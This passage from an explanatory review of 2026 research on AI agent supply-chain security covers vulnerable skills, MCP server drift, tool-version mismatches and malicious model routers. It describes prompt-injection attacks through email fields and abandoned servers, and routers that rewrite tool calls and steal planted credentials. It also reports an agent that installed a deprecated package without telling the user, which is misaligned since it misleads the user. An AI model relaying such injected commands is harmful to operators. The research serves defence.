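The 1,555 skills in the first row are half of those whose package versions the researchers could determine. In 78% of those 1,555, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill. The scanner sometimes had to choose a version itself, and the figure falls to 57% when counting only versions that authors had pinned. Copying package lists repeated the same vulnerable versions across skills. Lists from five authors account for 86% of the vulnerable exact Python pins, and one author had pasted the same list into 40 skills.

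The agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 47 of the 1,555 skills, or 3%. Many skills declare a package that they never load, or need it only for development. Others load it but never call the faulty function. An operator who rushed to fix every match in a vulnerability database would work mostly on flaws that the agent can't trigger.

Flaws in the skills' own scripts were much easier to exploit than vulnerable packages. Li and colleagues tested 40 flagged cases in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an attack can do no damage. Their harmless test attack succeeded against 21 of 22 flaws in the skills' code and none of 14 vulnerable packages. They chose many of the cases to cover different types of flaw, so the difference between scripts and packages is better supported than either success rate.

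The researchers also tested whether a working agent would pass an attacker's input on to the flaw. In their main example, a travel skill tells the agent to run a script with the name of a city. An attacker sends an e-mail with a command in the destination field, and the agent copies that text into the line that starts the script. The agent normally runs this line through a shell, a program that interprets typed commands, so the shell carries out the attacker's command before the travel script starts.

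The researchers gave 200 flagged skills to an agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The attack succeeded with 97 of them, or 48.5%. To find out whether the shell or the skill was responsible, they repeated those 97 attacks with and without a shell. With the shell, 92 succeeded again. With a tool that passes text directly to the script, only 10 did. The attack therefore exploited a flaw in the skill itself in 5% of the original 200.

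Most of the successful attacks depended on how the agent ran commands, which a bill of materials for the skill would not record. The operator could block most of them by replacing one tool, without repairing any skill. The exact rates probably depend on the model. In a smaller trial, GPT-4o refused text that obviously looked like code but could still pass on an attack that looked like an ordinary argument.

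Some skills also had risks in their prose, which a scan of their code would miss. The researchers estimated that 910 skills had a genuinely risky installation instruction in SKILL.md, compared with 40 in an installation script. An agent reads the instructions in SKILL.md whenever it uses the skill, though it doesn't necessarily follow them.

### A census of MCP servers

*Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) surveyed the official MCP registry, which listed 21,643 servers in August 2026. Kraishan could obtain source code for 14,353 of them and scanned it for 31 patterns that suggest a security weakness.

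The scan found a serious weakness in 11.1% of servers. Kraishan then checked a sample of 294 findings of all severities by hand and judged only 56% to be real. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimate to about 7.6%. The correction mattered most for code that might let an attacker run commands, where the rate dropped from 1.06% to 0.18%. The most common serious weakness was a server that accepted network connections too freely, for instance with authentication disabled by its developer. After correction, this affected 6.8% of servers. One person made all the judgements, so other reviewers might reach somewhat different figures.

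The scan found no hidden instructions in tool descriptions, but this is limited evidence of safety. The scan could recover tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories, and it would miss instructions an attacker had disguised. Operators also cannot check tool descriptions in the registry, which stores a server's name, packages and address but not the text that the server will place in the model's context.

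### Many tools, fewer independent services

Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, combined the listings of 17 marketplaces and found 124,267 different servers with 1.33 million tools. They grouped the tools by function and found that 98.5% had at least one alternative, which an operator could try if the tool failed. The remaining tools are spread over many specialised functions, so nearly a quarter of the 58,915 functions have only one tool.

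Alternative tools are often less independent than they look. Tang and colleagues describe 18 tools, all from different servers, that send e-mail through Gmail. If one developer abandons a tool, an agent can switch to another, but if Gmail is down, all 18 stop working. Shared dependencies like this are probably common, since *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a finding by Mastouri and colleagues that 92% of MCP tools wrap an existing programming interface. Tools that wrap the same service are no more independent than vendors A and B in the exchange-rate example.

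Servers can also share a host. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to connect to 179 remote MCP servers and reached 76. Of these, 65 were on the network of one company, Cloudflare. Sohail measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of each company's share:

0.855² + 3 × 0.039² + 2 × 0.013² = 0.736

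The index would be 1 if one company hosted everything, and Sohail treats anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated. But 56 of the 76 servers came from Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers itself, and all 56 used the same Smithery domain. If they are all on Cloudflare, Cloudflare hosts only 9 of the other 20 servers, and the index for those 20 is 0.275, which is still above Sohail's threshold but much less concentrated than the full sample.

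The sample also covers little of the official registry. Sohail found 29 remote servers there and treated them as the full set, but Kraishan found remote addresses in more than a third of the registry's 72,606 version records. Although a Cloudflare outage would cut off many MCP servers at once, a sample this small can't show what share of all servers it would affect.

### What registry surveys cannot see

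Many listed components may never be used. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 17,630 listings from six marketplaces and rejected more than half as invalid or of little value, including placeholders and abandoned projects. In Kraishan's census, the median server had one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. A flaw in a popular server counts only once in these surveys, the same as a flaw in a server that may have no users. *Exposed by Design* (2026) instead probes servers running on the internet, on the grounds that registry records are a poor guide to the security of live systems.

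Static analysis, which examines code without running it, also cannot determine which tool an agent will choose, because the model chooses while the agent is running. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications that connect to MCP servers and found that 63% let the model run an enabled tool without asking a person to approve the call.

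Even the list of available servers can be hard to find. Most of these applications store it in a file, but the file has no standard name. The most common name, mcp.json, appears in only 31% of the applications that use such a file. An automated auditor therefore can't rely on a fixed filename to find the list, as it can with an ordinary package manifest.

None of these surveys covers private systems. Jia and colleagues studied public skills on GitHub, and the surveys of MCP servers used public listings, so the refund agent's order-database server would not appear in any of them. Companies might check their internal tools more carefully than volunteers check public ones, or they might neglect them because outsiders can't see them. These surveys can't show which is more common.

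### Bills of materials for agents

Several proposals would extend the bill of materials from a package or skill to a whole agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) suggests adding the model and its training data, the prompts, the agent's initial memory and the MCP servers it connects to. Each server's entry would include its version, its permissions and a fingerprint of its files. This proposal has no working tool. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) offers a more limited record that covers only skills. It uses the CycloneDX format, so companies could load it into the software they already use to track vulnerabilities.

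Two agents with identical components can pose very different risks if their permissions differ. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes recording which data an agent can reach, which credentials it holds and which actions need approval, while referring to existing SBOMs for the packages. The retailer could then compare two versions of its refund agent and see that the new one can issue payments without a person's approval, even if every package is the same. *AgentFlow* (2026) uses an agent's source code to map which agents can call which tools and what those tools can access.

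*Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes keeping a separate record of each agent run, showing which skills were on the computer, which the agent could see and which it loaded. A retailer whose agent issued a mistaken refund could then check which instructions the agent had read. If companies were willing to share these records, they would also show which components agents use in practice.

A record of a run comes too late to prevent a mistake in that run. A list of dependencies made in advance can include fingerprints of files on the operator's own computer, but not of code that runs on a vendor's server.

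## Studies over time: tools that change or disappear

A list of dependencies can soon go out of date. In 2026, several teams tracked tools for weeks or months and found that many servers stop responding, and that some tools change their behaviour without a new version number.

### How many servers stop working

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,869 remote MCP servers from the hosting platform Smithery every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. Most of the failing servers either rejected the request or reported an internal error, which the paper attributes to incompatible updates. An agent that received these errors would at least know that it had lost a tool. But more than a quarter of the servers were already failing when the study began, so the sample probably includes many neglected projects. An agent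 that relies on a well-maintained server may face a much lower risk.

It can be hard to tell from outside why a call failed. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) replayed 246 recorded agent runs against live servers, with no model involved, and completed 938 calls on 113 servers. It counted a call as broken only if the failure could be traced to a changed interface or to data that no longer existed. If every unexplained failure were also lasting, at most 26% of calls would be broken.

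### How often tools change

Liu and colleagues also examined the version histories of 515 MCP servers on npm, the JavaScript package registry. Kraishan compared successive entries in the official MCP registry for 8,900 servers with more than one published version. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) reconstructed 120 snapshots of the same registry covering 89 days.

| Study | What it followed | Period | Result |
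|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Tools in 515 npm packages | First to latest version | Developers modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped 22.1% |
| Kraishan | Registry entries of servers with several versions | Up to 11 months | 51.1% changed their description, packages or address |
| Bharti | Registry entries of all servers present at the start | 30 days | 11.9% changed |
| Bharti | The same, in a smaller early group | 89 days | 19.1% changed |

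The results differ partly because the studies counted different things. Kraishan left out servers with only one version, which could not have changed in the registry. If those servers are included, the 4,547 that changed are 21% of the registry. Liu and colleagues followed each package over its whole life and looked at the tools themselves, whose definitions the registry doesn't store. They also dropped packages they could not run, so their sample may favour actively maintained servers, which change more.

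Bharti found that change is concentrated in a few servers. Three-quarters of them never changed in the 89 days, while the busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes. This makes daily rates misleading. On a typical day, about 1.465% of servers changed. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, the share that had changed after 30 days would be:

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8%

The measured share was only a third of that, because the same servers kept changing. New servers were the least stable. In one group that Bharti followed, changes fell from 20.2 per 1,000 servers a day in the group's first week to 6.9 in its tenth.

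An operator who watches only names and version lists would miss many changes. Kraishan found that 40.6% of the servers with several versions had altered a description or destination while every identifier stayed the same. Most of these had only reworded a description, perhaps to correct a mistake. More worryingly, 370 servers kept their name but moved to a different host. Most were probably routine moves, but the protocol does not notify agents that already use the server, and neither the agents nor the registry can distinguish a move from a takeover. Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious security weakness. Kraishan suggests careless maintenance may explain both.

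### How agents cope with changed tools

To test whether such changes matter to agents, Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the code of 123 servers. They told it to preserve the original functions, and it imitated changes that real developers had made, such as adding an optional setting or rewording a description. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original servers and with later versions. A DeepSeek model graded how fully each agent completed its task, on a scale from 1 to 10.

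| Model | Original servers | After five rewrites | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original ticket tool accepted city names and returned the trains between the two cities. A rewritten description directed the agent to a second tool that looks up station codes. The agent used that tool, searched for trains between only one station in each city and produced an incomplete list. It received no error because every call succeeded.

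This example is typical of the errors that increased. The three strongest models made about a third more mistakes in planning and interpreting results, but they did not send significantly more malformed calls or choose the wrong tool much more often. Removing a tool made little difference, but adding one lowered scores by nearly a point on average, possibly because extra tools give the agent more ways to make mistakes.

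It is less clear that the agents failed to adapt. They read the new descriptions before each task and had no memory of the old ones, so they weren't following outdated habits. The rewritten tools may just have been harder to use. Liu and colleagues also compared 50 servers with real earlier versions, and GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower on the earlier ones. This is the reverse of what happens in an update, where newer tools replace older ones, though they take it as confirmation. The team had built the tasks around the current servers, so some older versions may have lacked a useful function.

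### Changed behaviour behind the same version number

A tool's behavior can also change while its description stays the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed test calls to try to detect this.

1. When an operator first approves a tool, ProbeID sends it up to 512 valid test calls and records the responses.
2. It removes details that differ every time, such as timestamps and request numbers.
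3. Before the agent uses the tool again, ProbeID repeats a secret random selection of the test calls.
4. It scores how far each new response differs from the recorded one, from 0 to 1, and blocks the tool if the average is too high.

The retailer in the refund example could record that a certain closed order cost 134 Singapore dollars. If the database tool later switched to cents and returned 13,400 for that order, ProbeID could detect the change. The method works much less well for an exchange-rate feed, because the correct answer changes every day. It also doesn't suit a live payment tool, since each test call would move money.

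The number of test calls needed to detect a change depends on how much of the tool's behaviour has changed. Suppose the change affects a fraction φ of inputs and ProbeID blocks the tool after any difference. The chance that *m* random test calls all miss the change is (1 − φ)ᵐ. If 5% of inputs are affected, 8 calls miss the change 66% of the time and 64 calls miss it 4% of the time. Real tools give slightly varying answers, so a practical check must tolerate small differences, which makes it miss more changes. In one experiment with a tolerant threshold, the full set of test calls missed a change to 5% of inputs on 14 of 22 tools.

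Chen and colleagues repeated their test calls to 59 tools on 16 public servers eleven times over eleven weeks. They had pinned every server to an exact version, but seven tools still changed their responses:

- Three weather tools had new content, as they should.
- A tool that recommends pages from Amazon's cloud documentation drifted until, after 55 days, its responses had nothing in common with the recorded ones.
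- Three tools worded their error messages differently after the team reinstalled the same versions. The software kit they were built with accepted a range of versions of another library, and the reinstallation brought in a newer one.

None of these changes looked malicious. But they limit the prediction that pinning protects an agent from unwanted changes, because a pinned tool's transitive dependencies and the content it fetched could still change.

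The researchers then tested ProbeID with a working agent. They replaced tools on four servers with copies that kept the original descriptions but returned some wrong values, and gave the agent 16 tasks. Afterwards, they repeated each call on the genuine tool to see which results had been wrong.

| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned a wrong value | 93 of 1,476 | 20 of 1,159 |
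| Tasks with at least one wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls that ProbeID refused | – | 102 |

ProbeID never rejected a genuine tool, but more than half of the tasks still contained a wrong value. All the remaining errors came from two tools. One worked on data that the agent had created earlier in the task, but ProbeID's test calls used data that didn't exist. The other accepted so few kinds of input that ProbeID could make only seven different test calls, none of which revealed the change.

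The usual measure of task success was 100% with and without the altered tools, so an operator who tracked only completed tasks would have seen no problem. A full ProbeID check can require 512 calls, which takes time, and the method assumes that the tool was trustworthy when the operator first recorded its answers.

### Valid calls that change meaning

A program may hold an agent's tool call while a person approves it, and the tool may change in the meantime. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that the same call can then have a different effect even though it is still valid.

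Their main example is GitHub's MCP server, which has a tool for creating repositories, the folders in which developers keep code. The tool has an optional field called "private". If a call omits it, version 1.3 creates a public repository and version 1.4 creates a private one. The failure could happen like this:

1. An agent connects to version 1.4 and reads that new repositories are private by default.
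2. A user asks for a private repository named "payroll". The model writes a call that contains only the name, which is correct for version 1.4.
3. The program holds the call until a manager approves it.
4. Meanwhile, engineers return the server to version 1.3 because of an unrelated fault.
5. The manager approves the call. Version 1.3 accepts it and creates a public repository.

The call is valid in both versions of the tool, so it passes a format check. An ordinary MCP call includes the tool's name and arguments but not which version's description the model used, so the server cannot detect a mismatch.

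Kim and Kang reproduced this with the released GitHub software and a local recorder, so they exposed no real code. When they rolled the servers back while calls were waiting, every waiting call requested a public repository. In another test, they changed a default setting on an invented tool while 12 calls from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, were waiting for permission. All 12 had the new effect. These tests show that the failure can happen with real products, but not how often, because the researchers arranged the timing.

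The GitHub problem is easy to fix, because both versions create a private repository if the model writes "private: true" in the call. But no field in the call would have prevented the problem with DBHub, a database server. Two versions of it gave the model the same description of a tool, yet in read-only mode the older version changed the database and the newer one refused.

Kim and Kang propose a more general remedy, which they call formation-consistent dispatch. The agent's program records which version of the tool the model saw when it wrote the call. While that version is still in service, only it may carry out the call. The program may name one replacement in advance, but only after checking in the replacement's source code that this call would stay within its permitted effects. If neither version is available, the program blocks the call and the model must write a new one.

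The researchers compared this rule with simpler ones on six waiting calls. After the version change, three of the calls would still create a private repository and the other three would create a public one.

| Rule | Private repositories created | Public repositories created |
|---|---|---|
| Formation-consistent dispatch | 3 | 0 |
| Only the exact original version may act | 0 | 0 |
| The new version may carry out any call | 3 | 3 |

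The strict rule was just as safe, so the proposal's benefit is that it blocks fewer harmless calls. Six calls are too few to show how large that benefit would be in practice.

The proposal also takes considerable work, because someone must write and review a profile of each tool, which the program uses to read the tool's effects from its source code. Four profiles covered 32 official releases, of which 29 needed no further changes and three needed a closer look. That is encouraging for open-source tools, but operators usually can't inspect the code behind a company's private server. Operators must also trust the reviewers, the gateway and the records of which version is running. Many could get the same safety by having the model rewrite any waiting call after a tool changes, although a person might then have to approve the call twice.

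### Abandoned servers that agents remember

A model's own knowledge can also be outdated. When a developer asks a coding agent to "set up a GitHub MCP", the agent may choose a package from its training data. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports on a study by Glow Labs, which is part of a security company. In transcripts of coding sessions, Glow Labs found agents installing or suggesting abandoned MCP servers. In the GitHub case, the agent chose an old demonstration server from Anthropic over the one that GitHub maintains.

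Glow Labs studied only sessions in which an abandoned server had come up, so its figures don't measure how common such sessions are. In 98% of those sessions, the agent appeared to have taken the server's name from its training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package by name. The pattern appeared in several coding products and in models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Glow Labs found four serious vulnerabilities in the old servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. An attacker can use it to run any command on the developer's computer through indirect prompt injection. The maintainers closed the report as out of scope, saying they had archived the server in May 2025 and no longer maintained it, so no fix would come from that repository. They said they would consider marking the npm package as deprecated, which would warn users.

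A deprecation warning may not stop an agent from installing a package. In one session, the agent looked up the package, read that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user. The owners can't remove the abandoned packages, because npm's rules prevent them from withdrawing packages that are still popular. Developers and automated systems have downloaded the abandoned packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025, though downloads are a poor measure of use. Glow Labs has seen no attacks that exploit the flaws.

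A package's owner cannot remove its name from the model's memory. The older packages still install and may still work, so the agent gets no error that would prompt it to look for a newer one.

### Drift among reported bugs

*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* examined a random sample of 385 resolved bug reports and code fixes, drawn from 13,602 in 40 popular open-source projects for building or running agents. It traced 21.9% of the faults to dependency drift. Another 28.0% occurred because one component produced data in a format that another did not accept. Some of those mismatches may also have begun when a component changed.

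Drift is therefore a common cause of the faults that developers find and fix. Its share of all faults may be higher or lower, because developers are less likely to report silent failures. The sample also represents the software used to build agents better than it represents agents in use, since 234 of the faults came from development frameworks and only 37 from finished applications.

### Finding and repairing outdated skills

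Skills go out of date when the services and packages they mention change. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) covers eight kinds of change, including moved web addresses, new package versions, altered settings and different login methods. An automated monitor could check every address and version number in a skill, but many of them don't affect whether the skill works. An outdated version number may stop a skill from working if it appears in an installation command, but may be harmless in a comment.

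Fan and colleagues' program, SkillGuard, uses a language model to decide which details a skill needs to work, then checks only those. On 599 test cases in which nothing important had changed, it raised no false alarms, while a monitor that checked everything raised them in 40% of cases. When the researchers supplied a list of known changes, SkillGuard with the best of five language models identified 76% of those that affected a skill.

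Finding changes without such a list is harder. SkillGuard, which can check package registries and test web addresses, is best at finding changes that leave a public record. In a trial on 49 real skills, at least 86% of the problems it reported were genuine. But it can miss a service that keeps its address and returns data in a new format, or one that changes its behavior without public notice.

SkillGuard also helped models repair skills. Models told only that a skill was out of date repaired it in 10% of cases, compared with 78% when SkillGuard identified the detail that had changed. A repair counted as successful if the new value had replaced the old one in the text, which does not guarantee that the skill works.

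In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied repairs to short programs after 60 documented changes in the programming systems Python and Node.js and the database SQLite. In one case, Python's function for adding numbers had become more precise, so its totals no longer matched those in an old ledger. A repaired program could run without an error and still give the wrong result.

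The researchers assembled possible repairs from prepared pieces of code and tested each wrong one on typical inputs. On average, 41.0% of the wrong repairs passed. Adding one unusual input, based on the release note for the change, reduced this to 6.5%. A retailer that lets a model update its refund skill would learn more from testing the case the release note describes than from testing another ordinary refund.

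The extra input was less effective against some programs that models wrote from scratch. For gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, it cut the share of wrong programs that passed from 51.7% to 11.4%, counting only programs that ran without errors on typical inputs. GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost commercial model from OpenAI, wrote few wrong programs, but 48.1% of those still passed.

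## Field measurements of third-party model routers

Most of the changes in the previous section came from routine maintenance or neglect. A router's operator can change an agent's behaviour deliberately, because every request to the model and every reply passes through the router. In 2026, researchers measured how often operators abuse this access and tested two ways to remove it.

### One refund request through a router

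Encryption does not hide an agent's traffic from a router. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the standard that protects web connections, covers only the path between two endpoints. The retailer has entered the router's address as its endpoint, so the encrypted connection ends there and the router opens a second one to the model provider. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the whole exchange is in plain text at the router, between the two connections.

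Suppose the refund agent uses a router when the customer writes about her broken lamp.

1. The retailer's program sends the router the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions, the customer's e-mail and her order. The router's operator can copy any of this.
2. The router adds its own provider key and forwards the request. The operator could also edit the request or send it to a cheaper model.
3. The model asks for a payment of 100 US dollars to the customer's card, and the provider returns this tool call to the router.
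4. The router passes the call on. If the operator has changed the amount or the recipient, the retailer's program still receives a well-formed call and carries it out.
5. The payment tool's confirmation travels back to the model through the same router, so the operator can edit that too.

The payment company receives a valid request from the retailer, and the model's context shows the refund as originally requested. The retailer would have to compare the payment with the order to notice the theft. The retailer's payment credential is safe if only the payment tool holds it, but the router's operator can read any credential that enters the context, and some skills print credentials there.

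Unlike prompt injection, this attack does not need to change the model's behavior, so training a model to refuse malicious instructions does not help. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the weakness a "response-path integrity gap", meaning that the agent carries out any valid tool call without checking that the model generated it.

A request may also pass through several routers in a row. The blog post *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026) gives the example of a developer who buys access from a reseller. The reseller buys from an aggregator, the aggregator uses the commercial router OpenRouter, and OpenRouter contacts the company that runs the model. All of them can read the traffic, but the developer chose only the reseller.

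### Bait credentials in 428 routers

Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. They bought access to the paid routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify-hosted shops, and found the free ones in public online communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, they ran a coding agent through each router in a sandbox, carried out every tool call the router returned and watched for unexpected network connections and file changes.

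The researchers also exposed bait credentials to the routers, including keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the private key to a wallet containing a small amount of the cryptocurrency ether. The researchers could see any later use of the AWS keys.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote tool calls to insert malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted AWS key | 0 | 17 |
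| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The true numbers could be higher. An operator who copied a key without using it left no trace. Also, two of the free routers tampered only under certain conditions. One behaved normally for its first 50 requests. The other attacked only agents working without human approval, and only on projects in two programming languages. Other routers may have had conditions that the tests never met.

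The paid sample is too small to show whether paying makes a customer safer. One router in 28 is 3.6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 18%. The absence of key theft among paid routers is also weak evidence, because if they used planted AWS keys as often as free routers did, a sample of 28 would still show no theft about 30% of the time.

Liu and colleagues then studied how an honest router can end up passing traffic to a dangerous one. They leaked an OpenAI key in forums and chat groups that router operators use, and strangers generated 100 million tokens with it. They also set up poorly secured routers as decoys. Other services began sending customers' traffic through the decoys, which exposed 99 credentials and 440 coding sessions to the researchers. In 401 of those sessions, the agent could run commands without approval. The decoys had become transitive dependencies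 that these users had no way to see.

### Whether relays deliver what customers buy

A dishonest operator can also cheat customers without attacking their computers. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 routers (also called relays) that sold access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, and the other ten charged the same or more.

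To check which model customers were getting, the researchers chose 25 questions for each model that it usually answered correctly and at least two cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official service. At least one model performed differently from the official version at seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the results suggest a link with price but don't establish one.

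Two cheap relays scored 41% and 42% on the Claude questions, compared with at least 99% through the official service. A relay can score low without substituting another model, because hidden instructions can also lower the score. In an early trial, Claude's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 when the researchers removed an instruction about refusing.

A normal score does not rule out substitution either. The researchers simulated a relay that sent a quarter of its Astra traffic to GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, and their test detected it only 4% of the time. When the relay switched half the traffic, the test detected it 78% of the time.

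The researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. Nine differed from the official version both times, five only the first time and two only the second. At one full-price relay, Astra's accuracy fell from normal to about 25 points below the official service. The relay sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and sometimes answered the same question correctly. It may have been sending part of its traffic to an older model. A customer who tested a relay once before signing up could miss such a change.

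Four relays also returned tool calls when the request had forbidden them, which the official services never did. Of the 30 calls, all to a dummy tool that did nothing, 24 came from one relay. None occurred in the second round. The researchers couldn't tell whether the relay or something further along the chain had caused them. The retailer can protect itself by having its own program reject any call the retailer has not allowed.

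For some requests, five relays reported at least 4,200 more input tokens than the official service. For one question, the official service counted 36 input tokens, while three of these relays reported more than 4,400. The surplus was almost identical at all three, so each may have added the same long set of instructions to the request. If so, customers' agents were following instructions the customers had never seen. The relays may instead have changed how they counted tokens. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of the five relays, and that relay charged for the extra tokens.

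### From cheap resellers to commercial routers

Wu and colleagues found no malicious code in 3,332 responses, while Liu and colleagues caught 2.1% of their routers tampering. The two results may be compatible, because Wu and colleagues' responses came from only 20 relays. At a 2.1% rate, a sample of 20 would contain no tampering router about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also sent simple, separate requests without credentials, which may not trigger an attack aimed at working agents.

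Neither study shows how often established commercial routers misbehave. Liu and colleagues sampled a market of cheap resellers, mostly Chinese-language, and excluded routers that serve large companies. Wu and colleagues tested a non-random selection of English-language services that accepted cards or PayPal and small deposits. The operator of a large commercial router has contracts and a reputation to lose, so it may be less likely to steal. The studies also counted routers rather than traffic, so nine malicious routers could carry a large or negligible share of all agents' requests.

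Commercial routers do have the same access, however. Any ordinary router holds its customers' traffic in plain text, so even an honest operator's customers are exposed if someone breaks in, as attackers showed in 2026 when they compromised LiteLLM, a widely used gateway program.

Adding a router is also easy. Luo and colleagues found that 23 of 25 interactive agents and chat programs let users enter their own key or a different address for the model. The researchers chose the programs from the most-used applications on OpenRouter, so the sample probably favoured programs that work with routers.

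### What agents do with altered replies

A malicious reply does harm only if the agent acts on it. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 400 malicious changes to model replies on four coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode. The model provider was honest, and only the router altered the replies. The router replaced the whole reply at the crudest of four levels, while at the subtler levels a language model rewrote the reply so that the explanation fitted the malicious action.

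Without added protection, the agents' defence rate was 0% at every level. An attacker therefore doesn't need subtlety to get past the agent, though subtlety may help fool a person who reads the record later. A list of permitted commands and a second model that reviewed replies each stopped some of the attacks.

The usual checks on an agent's work may not reveal the change. When Luo and colleagues had a router alter repairs to Django, a framework for building websites, the code failed a hidden security test in 69.0% of cases, compared with 10.5% without tampering. In a larger set of programming exercises, the ordinary tests checked only whether the code worked, and 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed them contained the security weakness.

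Liu and colleagues tested a stricter filter that blocked commands using unapproved websites or software packages. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* reports that the filter stopped every attack in the first test and blocked 1% of harmless commands. In a second test, attackers who knew about the filter got past it every time. The filter can check only whether a command looks acceptable, because it has no copy of what the model wrote.

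### Replies signed by the model provider

A digital signature from the provider would let the agent's operator check who wrote a tool call. Luo and colleagues built a system for this, called sign-c. It borrows from DKIM, a standard that lets mail servers confirm that an e-mail's signed parts have not changed in transit.

The model provider signs the tool's name and arguments, together with a fingerprint of the request they answer. A small program on the agent operator's computer checks the signature before the agent acts. If the router changed a refund from 100 dollars to 1,000, the signature would no longer match. Removing the signature would not work either, because the program is configured to require one from this provider. The router's operator could still block the reply, but the failure would be obvious.

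Sign-c leaves the reply's prose unsigned because honest routers often reformat replies, and a signature covering every character would fail on many genuine ones. The system puts the tool call into a standard form before signing it, so changes in spacing or field order do not invalidate the signature.

In tests, sign-c rejected all 411 altered replies to coding tasks and none of 694 genuine replies from another set of tasks. Given that sample size, the rate of false rejections could be as high as about 0.4%, which would interrupt one in twelve tasks that need twenty calls. Signing and checking added about 3 milliseconds to replies that typically took almost 18 seconds. The tests did not cover replies that arrive in pieces, as many do when an agent shows text while the model is still generating it.

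The main obstacle is that signing requires model providers to take part. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls, and Luo and colleagues used their own signing program as a stand-in for a provider's. The operator must also get the provider's verification key through a channel that the router doesn't control. This could be difficult for customers who depend on a reseller for both access and software.

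### Routers that cannot read the traffic

A signature does not stop a router from stealing secrets, because the router reads the request before the provider signs anything. Sign-c has an optional encryption layer for this, but it too needs a program on the provider's side. AEGIS, a system by Xie and colleagues, requires no changes from the provider. It puts the part of the router that handles unencrypted text inside an enclave, a protected area of a computer that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter.

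1. The router's operator publishes the code that will run in the enclave. The customer, or a coding agent working for the customer, inspects the code, builds it and records its fingerprint.
2. At the start of a session, the hardware signs a statement of which code the enclave is running. A program on the customer's computer compares the fingerprints and sends nothing unless they match.
3. The enclave decrypts each request, forwards it unchanged to an address on a fixed list and returns the reply unchanged.
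4. The rest of the router chooses which provider account to use and bills the customer. It sees token counts, but not the text.

Xie and colleagues tried four attacks: altering a command, swapping a software package, tampering only under certain conditions, and copying secrets. All four worked against an ordinary router, but AEGIS blocked all of them. AEGIS also completed all 100 test requests to each of three services.

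AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same forwarding code took 3.7 milliseconds outside the enclave, so the protection accounted for 2.0 milliseconds. The total delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 milliseconds for a four-megabyte request, still short compared with the roughly one second a model call took in these tests.

| Problem | Sign-c | AEGIS |
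|---|---|---|
| Altered tool calls | Rejects them | Prevents them |
| Copied secrets | Only with the encryption layer | Prevents copying by the router |
| Overstated usage | Not covered | Not covered |
| Who must adopt it | Model provider | Router operator |

Customers of AEGIS must still trust the hardware maker, the model provider, the organisations that issue website certificates and the inspection of the code. The part of the code that handles plain text is only 851 lines long. When the researchers planted ten faults in it, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. A dishonest operator might hide a flaw more carefully than the researchers did.

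AEGIS also does not hide the size and timing of messages. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work in which an observer used such patterns to reconstruct parts of a model's replies. A router's operator is especially well placed to collect this information.

The protection covers only one router in a chain. One of the three services in the tests was OpenRouter, which is itself a router, so requests sent to it were in plain text again on arrival. Xie and colleagues propose that each enclave check the next one before forwarding anything, but their prototype does not do this yet.

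## Fault-injection experiments: tools that break or return wrong data

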